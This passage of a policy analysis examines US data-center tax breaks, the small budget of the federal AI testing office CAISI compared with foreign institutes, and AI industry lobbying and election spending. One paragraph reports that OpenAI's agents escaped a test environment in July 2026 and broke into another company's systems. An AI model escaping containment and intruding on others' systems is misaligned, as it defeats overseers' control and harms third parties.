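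Construction also provides well-paid work for people without a college degree. A fully trained electrician in Virginia can earn about $116,000 a year, and one union's apprenticeship classes grew from 300 to 500 people. Even using their lower estimate of the exemption's influence, Justice and Shepherd found that each dollar Georgia gave up added $2.86 to the state's economy, whereas it would have added $1.32 if the state had spent it on public services.

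That estimate is the best evidence for the exemptions, but most of the added value goes to workers and companies, not to the treasury. In fiscal 2025 Georgia gave up about $474 million in state revenue and got back $41.5 million, or 9 cents on the dollar, based on figures from Justice and Shepherd and the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts (2025). Justice and Shepherd's forecast of a $625 million state revenue loss in 2026 also looks too low, since newer figures from Good Jobs First imply a loss of about $1.4 billion.

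JLARC's audit gives little support to another argument for the tax breaks, that data centers benefit other customers by paying for a larger and more modern electric grid. The commission found that data centers were covering their share of current costs, but expected their growth to raise everyone's bills. By 2040 a typical household served by Virginia's largest utility could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month. The utility's customers could also have to pay for power plants and lines built for data centers that later close or never open.

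### Why safety research doesn't start the same contest

Safety research would create few jobs mainly because its budgets are small. If one researcher costs $300,000 a year, including computing, Virginia's $1.94 billion would pay for nearly 6,500 researchers, about two-thirds of the 9,395 direct jobs that data centers reported. CAISI's $10 million would pay for 33. Research on that scale also doesn't require a 1,500-person construction crew or give a governor a groundbreaking ceremony to hold.

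States have reason to outbid one another for data centers but to let other states fund safety research. A state that doesn't attract a data center loses the property tax and construction work to a rival. A state that doesn't fund safety research can still benefit if another state does, as with Olson's collective goods. Suppose a $10 million safety program is worth $200 million to the country, spread evenly over the 50 states. The state that funds it gets $4 million in benefits, for a net loss of $6 million, while every other state gets $4 million in benefits without paying.

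States might compete to host a large federal safety laboratory, but Congress would first have to fund one.

### Attempts to end the exemptions

By March 2026 more than a dozen states were limiting or rewriting their exemptions, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026). Their reasons included the exemptions' rising cost and residents' anger over noise and electricity bills.

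In Virginia, the state Senate voted to end the data center tax exemption on January 1, 2027, eight years early. It wanted to spend the revenue on transportation and water projects, according to Mountain Media News' *Senators propose phasing out data center tax credit, House budget keeps it*. The House wanted to keep the exemption and add clean-energy conditions. Governor Abigail Spanberger was wary of breaking commitments to companies that had already invested. Louise Lucas, who chairs the Senate finance committee, asked what the Senate should cut instead of the exemption, and listed teacher raises, health insurance assistance and childcare, AP (2026) reported.

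The dispute kept Virginia from passing a budget in its regular session. In June, legislators agreed to keep the exemption and tax data centers' electricity use at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. The state will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year (Williams Mullen, *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers*, 2026). The tax can therefore recover at most 31 percent of what the exemption cost in fiscal 2025. Senators have promised to keep trying to repeal the exemption (Andrews, *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger’s desk*, 2026).

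Other states have mostly stopped short of full repeal:

- **Ohio:** Governor Mike DeWine paused the program for new applicants after the yearly loss nearly tripled.
- **Illinois:** The governor announced a two-year suspension in February 2026.
- **Arizona:** The 2026 budget froze the exemption through 2029, according to Priest (2026), in *Data centers dominated 2026 session*.
- **Maine:** A new law excludes data centers that open on or after August 1, 2026, from certain incentives, according to Thomson Reuters.
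- **Minnesota:** The state ended its exemption for data centers' electricity but not the one for their equipment, according to the AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Limit Corporate Tax Exemptions*.

Pausing new applications is easier than taking the exemption away from companies that already have it, because those companies chose their sites based on costs over 15 to 20 years.

Texas may go further and repeal its exemption. Governor Greg Abbott asked the legislature to do so in June 2026, and on November 9 legislators filed at least five repeal bills. By that evening, 23 of the 31 senators and senators-elect had signed on to one of them, SB 293. Its author says it would end the exemption even for the 138 data centers that already have it, 59 of which received it in 2026. A House bill, HB 167, would let those data centers keep the exemption until their terms expire.

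In response, the law firm Holland & Knight has set up a Texas Data Center Association to represent the companies before the legislature, according to Mondaq's *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk*. The session opens on January 12, 2027. Different parties will control the two chambers, so repeal will need votes from both parties.

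## 2023 to early 2026: safety institutes founded on small budgets

While states were waiving billions of dollars in tax to attract data centers, the Biden administration opened the first federal office for AI safety without a law establishing it or an appropriation funding it. President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023. Days later, at an AI safety summit in Britain, the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute to help carry out the order, according to NIST. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo placed it inside NIST and chose Elizabeth Kelly as its first director, according to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The institute became CAISI in 2025.

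A president can set up such an office within days, because he is only reorganizing work an agency already has the power to do. But he cannot appropriate money for it, and the next president can rename it, redirect it or close it just as quickly.

### The first $10 million

In January 2024 the Democratic senators Maria Cantwell and Martin Heinrich and the Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds asked the Senate Appropriations Committee for $10 million to start the U.S. AI Safety Institute, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). Congress agreed that March to provide "up to $10 million". Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, called this a "strong down payment" in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. The four senators praised it as "initial funding", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell,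 Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

The institute's supporters got the full $10 million they had asked for. They had practical reasons to ask for little. Nearly half the fiscal year was over by the time the law passed, and a new office could not have hired many people in the remaining months. But the $10 million became the starting point for later years' budgets.

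| Fiscal year | CAISI | How Congress provided it | All AI research at NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | Regular appropriation, March 2024 | $41.6 million |
| 2025 | $10 million | Full-year continuing resolution | $47.1 million (estimate) |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Regular appropriation, January 2026 | At least $55 million |

The NIST totals for 2024 and 2025 come from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report by the program that coordinates federal computing research. The 2026 figure comes from the appropriators, who may count the work differently. If the figures are comparable, NIST's AI research budget grew by about a third in two years, but none of the increase went to CAISI, whose share fell from 24 percent to 18 percent.

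CAISI's duties grew in the meantime. The 2026 agreement directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and to examine foreign models, according to MeriTalk. That year, appropriators gave the Energy Department's science office an extra $160 million, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*, an increase 16 times the size of CAISI's budget.

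### Why the 2024 bills failed

The institute's supporters also tried to establish it in law. Cantwell and Young introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2024 with the Democrat John Hickenlooper and the Republican Marsha Blackburn. By December the bill had nine sponsors, four from each party and one independent (U.S. Senate, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, 2024). The House had its own bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act.

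Negotiators could probably have settled the differences between the two bills. For example, the House version made the head of NIST responsible for setting up the new body. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) notes that the Senate version left this to "the Director" without specifying which one.

The serious obstacle was Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee postponed its work on the bill several times before approving it. It rejected amendments from Cruz that would have weakened Biden's executive order. He then complained that the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute", MeriTalk reported. He objected to NIST guiding other agencies and companies in writing standards the government might use to regulate AI. He also objected that NIST's guide to generative AI listed misinformation, environmental damage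 and social bias among the risks.

After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, the bill's supporters had new reason to hurry because he had promised to repeal the order that led to the institute. Members of both parties hoped to pass a version of it before he took office, possibly as part of the annual defense authorization act, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. But leaders rarely add a disputed bill to the defense act in the last weeks of a session, when one senator's objection can add days of debate. Cruz and a few other Republicans kept this bill and several other AI measures out of must-pass legislation, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

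The bill had sponsors from both parties and support from industry but never got a vote in the full Senate, so its failure doesn't show that most legislators opposed the institute. Cruz did oppose it, although Wilson's classification suggests indifference to safety research. He saw the institute as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation, and the costs of regulation fall on identifiable groups. A small research office can therefore attract the same opposition as a regulator, even when the companies concerned support it.

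The institute kept its $10 million when the bill failed, but the failure let the next administration decide the institute's name and duties. It also left appropriators with no authorized sum that anyone could hold them to.

### What the Senate roadmap asked for

In May 2024, two months after Congress provided the first $10 million, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a roadmap for AI policy. Schumer had formed the group with fellow senators Rounds, Heinrich and Young, and three of the four had also signed the January letter. Over the previous year, the group had organized briefings and nine forums, at which more than 150 experts spoke. One forum was about safeguarding against the risks of AI.

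The group of senators asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI "as soon as possible", a figure it took from the National Security Commission on AI. To reach that level sooner, it encouraged appropriators to write an emergency spending bill. Emergency spending doesn't count against the usual caps, so the money would not have had to come out of other programs.

The senators' list of twelve priorities for the money included research across the government, the unfunded science programs of the CHIPS and Science Act, the design of advanced AI chips, public computing for researchers and grants to protect elections. One item covered the AI Safety Institute, NIST's testing facilities and the backlog of repairs to NIST's buildings, but the senators named no sum for the institute.

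Some of the other money would have supported safety too. For example, the senators wanted the research program to cover transparency and explainability. They also wrote a separate list for defense, again without a total. Two of its first items were tools for evaluating AI models at the agency that maintains nuclear weapons, and work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI could make worse. This fits the national-security legibility explanation, because the senators could assign dangers involving weapons to agencies with established missions and large budgets.

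Apart from their spending proposals, the senators encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that failed industry standards. They did not propose a testing requirement themselves, but asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release and to write legislation for research on the risks of AI. The privacy association IAPP noted in *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* that the senators made minimal calls for explicit guardrails.

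Congress probably provided about $3 billion for AI research in fiscal 2025, or about 9 percent of the $32 billion goal. It had approved about $2.98 billion for 2024, and the administration requested $3.32 billion for 2025, according to NITRD. CSIS reported $3.3 billion as actual spending for 2025, but that figure matches the request, and Congress funded research that year at the 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. Civilian research alone may have received less than $3 billion, because NITRD's list of agencies includes parts of the Defense Department.

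For 2026, the Trump administration requested $1.83 billion for research mainly about AI, including defense research, down 22 percent from $2.36 billion in 2025. NIST was one of the few agencies for which it proposed an increase, though only from $47.1 million to $47.8 million.

These figures suggest that Congress does not always favor capability over safety when it has the choice. AI research in general received less than a tenth of what its advocates wanted, while the safety institute received all of its first request. The most striking difference is in the size of the requests. The senators who did most for the institute asked for $10 million for it in January and $32 billion for AI in general in May. Comparing the two sums exaggerates their preference, because the first was meant to start an office and the second was a long-term goal for the whole government. But none of these senators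 proposed a long-term sum for the institute.

### Did legislators doubt the danger?

The request may have been small because legislators did not believe AI was likely to cause a catastrophe. That belief may be mistaken, but it would explain their votes even without lobbying or the prospect of factory jobs in their districts.

How strong would the doubts have to be? Suppose Congress considered raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $80 million, roughly what the British institute receives. Let p be the chance of an AI disaster in a given year, L the loss it would cause and r the fraction of that expected loss that better testing would prevent. The extra $70 million is worth spending if

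p × L × r > $70 million

If the disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, testing has to prevent only 0.7 percent of the expected loss to justify its cost. If the chance is 0.1 percent, testing has to prevent 7 percent, and at 0.01 percent it has to prevent 70 percent. A legislator can therefore think a disaster very unlikely and still have reason to pay for more testing, unless they also doubt that testing works.

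That second doubt is reasonable, because CAISI depends on companies to share their models voluntarily and cannot stop a release. If a company can ignore a bad result, r may be close to zero however good the tests are. But a legislator with this worry should want to give the office more authority, whereas most opponents of the 2024 bill thought the office already had too much influence.

There is little direct evidence about legislators' beliefs. The members of the working group took extreme risks seriously enough to mention "potential doomsday scenarios" in their introduction. Later they discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. They stressed how uncertain it was that anyone would achieve AGI, and asked committees to estimate both its likelihood and the size of the risks. They were uncertain about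 the danger but did not dismiss it, which should have made a testing office more attractive, since one purpose of such an office is to find out how dangerous the systems are.

The four senators chose to spend a year on AI, so they are not typical of Congress. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz et al., 2025) reports two surveys of a broader group, local officials, conducted in 2022 and in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT. Most officials supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported it more consistently, but by the second survey most Republicans had come to support it too. Many officials also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

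The officials' specific worries were mostly about surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, so their support for oversight doesn't show that they expected a catastrophe. They also don't vote on federal budgets. The survey still weakens the claim that politicians spend little on safety because they think AI is harmless. It is more consistent with the explanation that politicians are concerned about AI in general but have no firm view of the worst cases, and so no particular amount they want to spend on safety.

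Cruz attacked the institute over regulation and over what he considered left-wing ideas about bias and misinformation, so he did not need to dispute that an AI system might help someone build a biological weapon.

### Four governments compared

The table below lists spending by the United States and three other governments. The British, Canadian and European figures come from those governments' announcements. Some are yearly and others cover several years, so the rows are not directly comparable.

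| | Safety institute or office | Public computing or AI industry program | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | $10 million a year (fiscal 2024 to 2026) | $52.7 billion for the chip industry (2022); $30 million for research computing (2026) | The president created the office; Congress set the sums |
| **United Kingdom** | £100 million to start (2023); £66 million a year (2025) | £2 billion for the government's AI plan over several years (2025) | Ministers and the Treasury; Parliament approved the department's budget |
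| **Canada** | C$50 million over five years (2024) | C$2 billion for computing over five years (2024) | The cabinet, in its budget; Parliament approved it |
| **European Union** | €46.5 million to start its AI Office (2024) | €20 billion goal for very large AI computing centers, including private money (2025) | The European Commission, within budgets that member governments and the European Parliament had agreed |

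All four governments put more money into capability than into safety, so American budget procedure can't be the main reason for the gap. The size of the gap varies widely. Canada planned to spend 40 times as much on computing as on its safety institute. The United Kingdom's AI plan comes to roughly 8 to 10 times its institute's budget for each year the plan covers. In the United States, the chip subsidies, spread over five years, cost about 1,000 times as much as CAISI, but public research computing received only three times as much as CAISI.

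The European figure is the hardest to interpret. The AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act and also promotes the use of AI, so only part of its budget is safety spending. But the act requires companies that develop the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks at their own expense, so the EU may need a smaller public budget to get the same amount of testing. Low public spending on safety is therefore weaker evidence of neglect in Europe than in the United States, which has no such federal requirement.

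### Why the United Kingdom spent more

According to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026), CAISI's budget was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. The two budgets come to about $1.16 per person in the United Kingdom and 3 cents in the United States. Canada's institute gets about US$7 million a year, or 18 cents per person.

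Olson and Zeckhauser's work on alliances would predict the opposite, since the United States is by far the largest of the three. It also has far more of the world's leading AI companies, so it should have found testing easier to organize.

UK AISI got its money from ministers. In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. Ministers recruited Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written publicly about the dangers of superhuman AI, to chair it. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, at the summit where the United States announced its own institute. The government said it would keep the institute's annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. Parliament passed no law to create the institute and never voted on its budget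 separately.

*Executive control* of the budget explains how the United Kingdom could act so quickly. Sunak did not have to fit the £100 million into a spending bill that also funded the police and the weather service, and no senator could delay it. But this control does not guarantee generous funding. Canada's cabinet has similar control, and it chose to give its institute less money each year than Congress gave CAISI.

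*A smaller AI industry* could mean that fewer companies ask for subsidies and that ministers have less reason to fear that safety work might harm a major employer. Canada again complicates this explanation, because its AI industry is also much smaller than America's. In the United States, AI companies supported the institute, so there is little sign that their influence kept its budget down. The size of the industry may still have affected what ministers hoped to gain, since a country with few leading AI companies can use expert testers to get access to foreign companies and a say in how governments deal with them.

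*Ministerial interest* best explains the size of the original budget. Sunak wanted the United Kingdom to lead the world on AI safety, and he hosted the first international summit on the subject, which foreign leaders attended. Safety spending usually gives politicians nothing to claim credit for, but Sunak could point to the summit and plausibly claim to have founded his country's work on AI safety.

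Sunak's interest can't explain why the safety institute's funding continued after he lost office in July 2024. The new Labour government soon shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects he had announced, saying he had never budgeted for them, but it kept the institute. At first, then, it cut planned capability spending while protecting safety spending. In June 2025, however, it promised £750 million for one of the shelved projects, a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

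The institute may have survived because it was cheap, already had respected staff and offered the new ministers a role in international negotiations. The first budget proved durable in both countries. British ministers started with £100 million and kept paying tens of millions of pounds a year, while American appropriators started with $10 million and approved the same sum twice more. Much of the difference between the two institutes may come from who chose the first figure. In Britain it was a prime minister who wanted a prominent international role, and in the United States it was four senators trying to add a new item to a nearly finished bill. This is a guess based on one example of each, and a less enthusiastic prime minister might have chosen a figure like Canada's.

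### From "safety" to "security"

Both institutes lost the word "safety" from their names in 2025. In February the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its budget did not shrink, and it continued to study accidents. In July it announced a £15 million fund, with Canadian and private partners, for research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

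In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The change reflected the Trump administration's move from AI safety toward rapid AI growth, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). CAISI would be the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. House members had already avoided the word "safety" in the title of their 2024 bill, which suggests the word had become a political problem before Trump returned to office.

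The US AI Safety Institute received the same $10 million for fiscal 2026 after it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This is some evidence that the word "safety" was not what kept its budget small. The evidence is limited because it covers only one appropriations cycle, and the administration had sent its request to Congress before it renamed the office. But appropriators had until January 2026 to change the sum, and they did increase funding for NIST's wider AI research.

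The new name may have helped the office survive under a president who had promised to repeal the order behind it, and it made it easier for Republicans to support a law on the subject. Cantwell and Young revived their bill in February 2026, and the House science committee later approved its own bill unanimously, according to FedScoop. The bills' progress also had other causes. Republicans now ran the administration that controlled the office, so they no longer had to worry that a Democratic president would use it to regulate companies, and AI systems had become much more capable.

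People outside government also adapted their language. In the letter that ARI and its partners sent to House appropriators in April 2026, the word "safety" appeared only in the name of one signatory.

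## 2023 to 2026: who lobbies and who pays for campaigns

The groups that signed the April 2026 letter were competing with a fast-growing industry lobby for legislators' attention. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. That is 13 times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026.

### What companies report

Companies and groups that lobby the federal government must file a report every quarter. These recent totals come from different quarters:

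| Company | Period | Federal lobbying in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| **Meta** | July to September 2026 | $5.9 million |
| **Amazon** | January to March 2026 | $4.4 million |
| **Google** | January to March 2026 | $2.9 million |
| **Nvidia** | July to September 2026 | $2.15 million |
| **Anthropic** | July to September 2026 | $2.11 million |
| **Microsoft** | Every quarter since 2021 | At least $2 million |
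| **OpenAI** | July to September 2026 | $1.53 million |

Meta's figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and Amazon's and Google's come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Microsoft's comes from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, which summarizes reporting by The Verge. The rest come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

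The older companies' totals cover much more than AI, including content moderation, trade and digital taxes, as Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes. The AI companies spend less, but their spending is growing quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent 61 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. (POGO is the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.)

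POGO put the three companies' spending in that quarter at $7.5 million, but their own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting. OpenAI and Anthropic define lobbying as the lobbying law does, while Nvidia uses the tax code's definition, which also covers work on state legislation. The companies' totals are therefore only roughly comparable.

Under the lobbying law, reports cover the cost of contacting federal officials and preparing to do so, but not advertising to the public, grants to think tanks or campaign spending. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their time on lobbying doesn't have to register, so a chief executive can visit the president without legally becoming a lobbyist.

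Six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Fortune (2026) reported 307 for the first quarter. These tallies exclude the nonprofits that argue for AI safety, so they can't show how far the companies outspend those groups.

### What the companies want

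Companies may lobby for subsidies and contracts, against regulation, or for more government testing. Lobbying filings don't easily show which of these a company wants. Companies must name the subjects and bills they discussed but not which side they took, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). For example, Anthropic listed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data center developers pay for their facilities' electricity costs, but the entry by itself doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted the bill to pass.

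Lobbying for subsidies was clearest in the campaign for the 2022 CHIPS Act. In the third quarter of 2026, Apple still listed American chip manufacturing among its lobbying subjects, according to UA.News. But OpenAI and Anthropic mostly listed regulatory issues, including copyright, children's safety and the oversight of advanced models.

Nvidia also wants permission to sell its chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by chief executive Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell an advanced chip to approved Chinese customers. Rivalry with China helped chip makers win subsidies from Congress, but it hurts those that want to export to China.

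If these filings are typical, record lobbying by AI developers does little to explain why Congress funds capability. The concentrated-benefits explanation depends more on chip makers and data center owners. But one quarter is a small sample, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell computing to the government, so contracts probably matter more to them.

### Campaign money on both sides

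AI companies and their executives also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mainly through super PACs. A super PAC can raise unlimited money and advertise for or against candidates, but it can't give them money or coordinate its spending with them.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants a single federal law with light rules to override state AI laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and supports stricter rules. Both networks have separate committees for Democrats and Republicans.

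| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest donors** | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million, to an associated nonprofit) |
| **Spending** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| **Candidates elected to Congress** | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

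Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) identifies the donors in the table, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the spending and results.

Filings with the Federal Election Commission show less spending. By November 6, super PACs on Leading the Future's side of the dispute had reported $27.9 million, and those that favor stricter rules had reported $44.4 million, according to Gage. These figures cover only advertising and similar spending for or against candidates. They would not include, for example, the $3 million Public First gave to another super PAC supporting the California state senator Scott Wiener (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

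Fundraising claims also need care. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS). On the other side, Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its gift on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), so it should not have paid for any of Public First's campaign advertising.

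The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary for a New York House seat in June. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's AI safety law, and a Public First committee spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost by 39 percent to 35, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, a summary of CNBC's reporting. But Leading the Future did not clearly gain an ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the group's role that Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million.

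Leading the Future's 41 wins are weak evidence of its influence because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. A group that backed 40 certain winners and 8 candidates with even chances would expect 44 wins even if its money changed nothing. Gage found that it entered three competitive races in the general election and lost them all. One was the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent more than $4.1 million on the Republican Darline Graham.

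Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance raised money from tech workers and teachers' unions. The two groups opposed ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. But nine were Republicans, and Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that year, so many would probably have lost anyway.

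None of these groups is known to have campaigned on research appropriations. A key dispute was whether federal law should override state laws, according to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, UA.News' summary of TechCrunch reporting. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that Alliance for a Better Future, which promotes AI and supports Republicans, spent $810,000 to help Susan Collins keep her Senate seat in Maine. Collins, who lost, chairs the committee that writes CAISI's budget, but White does not connect the spending with that budget.

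By November 2026 the cause of reducing catastrophic risk had rich donors, which further qualifies the claim that it lacks a constituency. Public First alone had spent more than twice what Congress gave CAISI over three years. But these donors paid to elect candidates who favored rules. They may have judged that a rule would achieve more than a research budget, since a rule makes developers pay for precautions themselves and doesn't need a new vote every year.

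### Why OpenAI wants a larger CAISI

Some industry lobbying supports safety spending. In June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went to Washington to ask Congress for more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). OpenAI wanted the department to hire specialists in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making CAISI the government's main institution for the safety of the most advanced models.

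OpenAI may want credible testing because customers have reason to doubt a company's assurances about its own product, and the government has secret information about weapons that companies lack. OpenAI argues that testing the most advanced systems takes expertise and access that no state can fully match. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the company also proposed making CAISI's evaluation of the most capable models mandatory. A voluntary process would have better suited a company that wanted testing only for show.

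OpenAI also wants one federal standard, and it describes a stronger CAISI as part of a "single national frontier safety regime". Its blueprint would write recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law, according to the Institute for Security + Technology.

*Relief from state laws* is harder to establish as a motive. OpenAI proposed copying state rules into federal law, which it would have little reason to do if it only wanted to escape them. But a single national law could protect it from stricter rules that states might pass later. Brockman's $25 million went to a group that wants to override state laws, although that was his own money.

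The evidence is clearest for another motive, *avoiding a requirement for government approval*. On the same trip, Altman urged Congress to reject proposals that would make developers get federal approval before releasing a model, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. Without that requirement, OpenAI could support a large testing budget and still decide for itself whether to release a model that did badly in the tests.

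OpenAI has presented its proposals as a package, so its public statements don't show whether it would still support a larger budget if CAISI could block a release, or if states kept their own laws. The answer would be a good test of its motives.

CAISI had not received a larger appropriation by the end of November, despite OpenAI's support. The stopgap explains some of the delay, but support from a leading company is not enough to win money quickly. No leading AI developer signed the April letter asking for that money, although a software industry association did.

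### Who would receive the money

Most of the 26 organizations that signed ARI's letter are advocacy groups, think tanks or trade associations. About seven could plausibly receive money for research or testing. They include Carnegie Mellon University, the University of California, Berkeley, the nonprofit laboratories FAR.AI and EleutherAI, and Trustible, which sells software for managing AI risks. Even these would gain little directly from a larger CAISI, because much of its budget would pay for its own staff and computing.

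There is no official count of safety researchers, but federal budgets give a rough idea of how many depend on Congress for funding. CAISI and the NSF's safety program together had about $20 million a year, enough for about 67 researchers at $300,000 each. Other federal grants fund some safety research. Many more researchers work for AI companies or donor-funded laboratories, and they have less reason to lobby for public money.

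The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that signed the letter, estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the tasks in the administration's AI plan. By the same arithmetic, that budget would support 280 people, fewer than the 324 lobbyists the six companies employed.

Universities are the best organized of the possible recipients. They have lobbyists, and according to the research on earmarks, their lobbying works much better when their own members of Congress sit on the appropriations committees. But a university benefits from more NSF money whether the grants go to safety or to another subject, so it has no particular reason to ask for safety research unless it already has a large group working on it.

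A growing audit industry could change this, because firms that conduct audits will have steady revenue and a reason to lobby if audits become routine. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House agreement that provides for external audits, Infobae reported. A House Democrat is also revising a bill to require audits when AI systems help build new models, according to Lau and colleagues.

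Those firms would benefit most from a law that requires audits at the developers' expense. They would also have reason to support public funding for NIST's standards, because an auditor needs an agreed standard to check a model against. But they might see free testing by CAISI as competition. An audit industry would therefore probably increase political support for standards more than for government testing or basic research.

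### Whether developers' own research is enough

AI developers already pay for a lot of safety work. They test models before release, build safeguards against misuse and study how to make models follow instructions. They also have direct access to the models and can pay salaries that CAISI can't match. If they do the safety work well, public money might only duplicate it.

This argument is strongest for problems that make a product worse. A model that ignores instructions is hard to sell, so its developer has good reason to fix it. The incentive is weaker when other people bear the losses. Suppose a $5 million test would prevent expected losses of $4 million to the developer and $16 million to others. The total benefit is four times the cost, but the developer would lose $1 million by running the test.

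In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Damage to OpenAI's reputation gave it some reason to prevent such incidents, and a court could make a developer pay for the harm it causes. But the largest disasters could cause more damage than a developer can pay for. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion in damage, its owners would lose at most $1 trillion, so they have no financial reason to consider the other $9 trillion.

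Developers also have little reason to share a method that would help a competitor, or to look hard for a danger that would delay their next model. Such research is more likely to need public money or a legal requirement.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much AI companies do on safety. Developers publish research and safety reports on their models, but federal law doesn't require them to disclose their safety spending. Their promises can also be short-lived. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

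Government testing is a useful check on the companies only if it is independent and somebody can see the results. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. It also reports, citing two unnamed former officials, that CAISI staff were recently asked by officials to report informally to a White House office. More money alone would not solve either problem.

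### Why lobbying totals are a poor measure of influence

Companies often lobby more when they are in danger of losing. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 AI bills since January 2025, about half of them meant to reduce harm from the technology, according to POGO. Nvidia spent more on lobbying in the summer quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, but by November the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill. Nvidia might have faced even tighter limits without its lobbying, so the spending totals can't show whether it worked.

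A company can also get the policy it wants while spending less on lobbying. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that Intel cut its lobbying budget substantially in 2025. Congress raised the tax credit for chip factories that same year, and legislators who already wanted factories in their states needed little persuasion.

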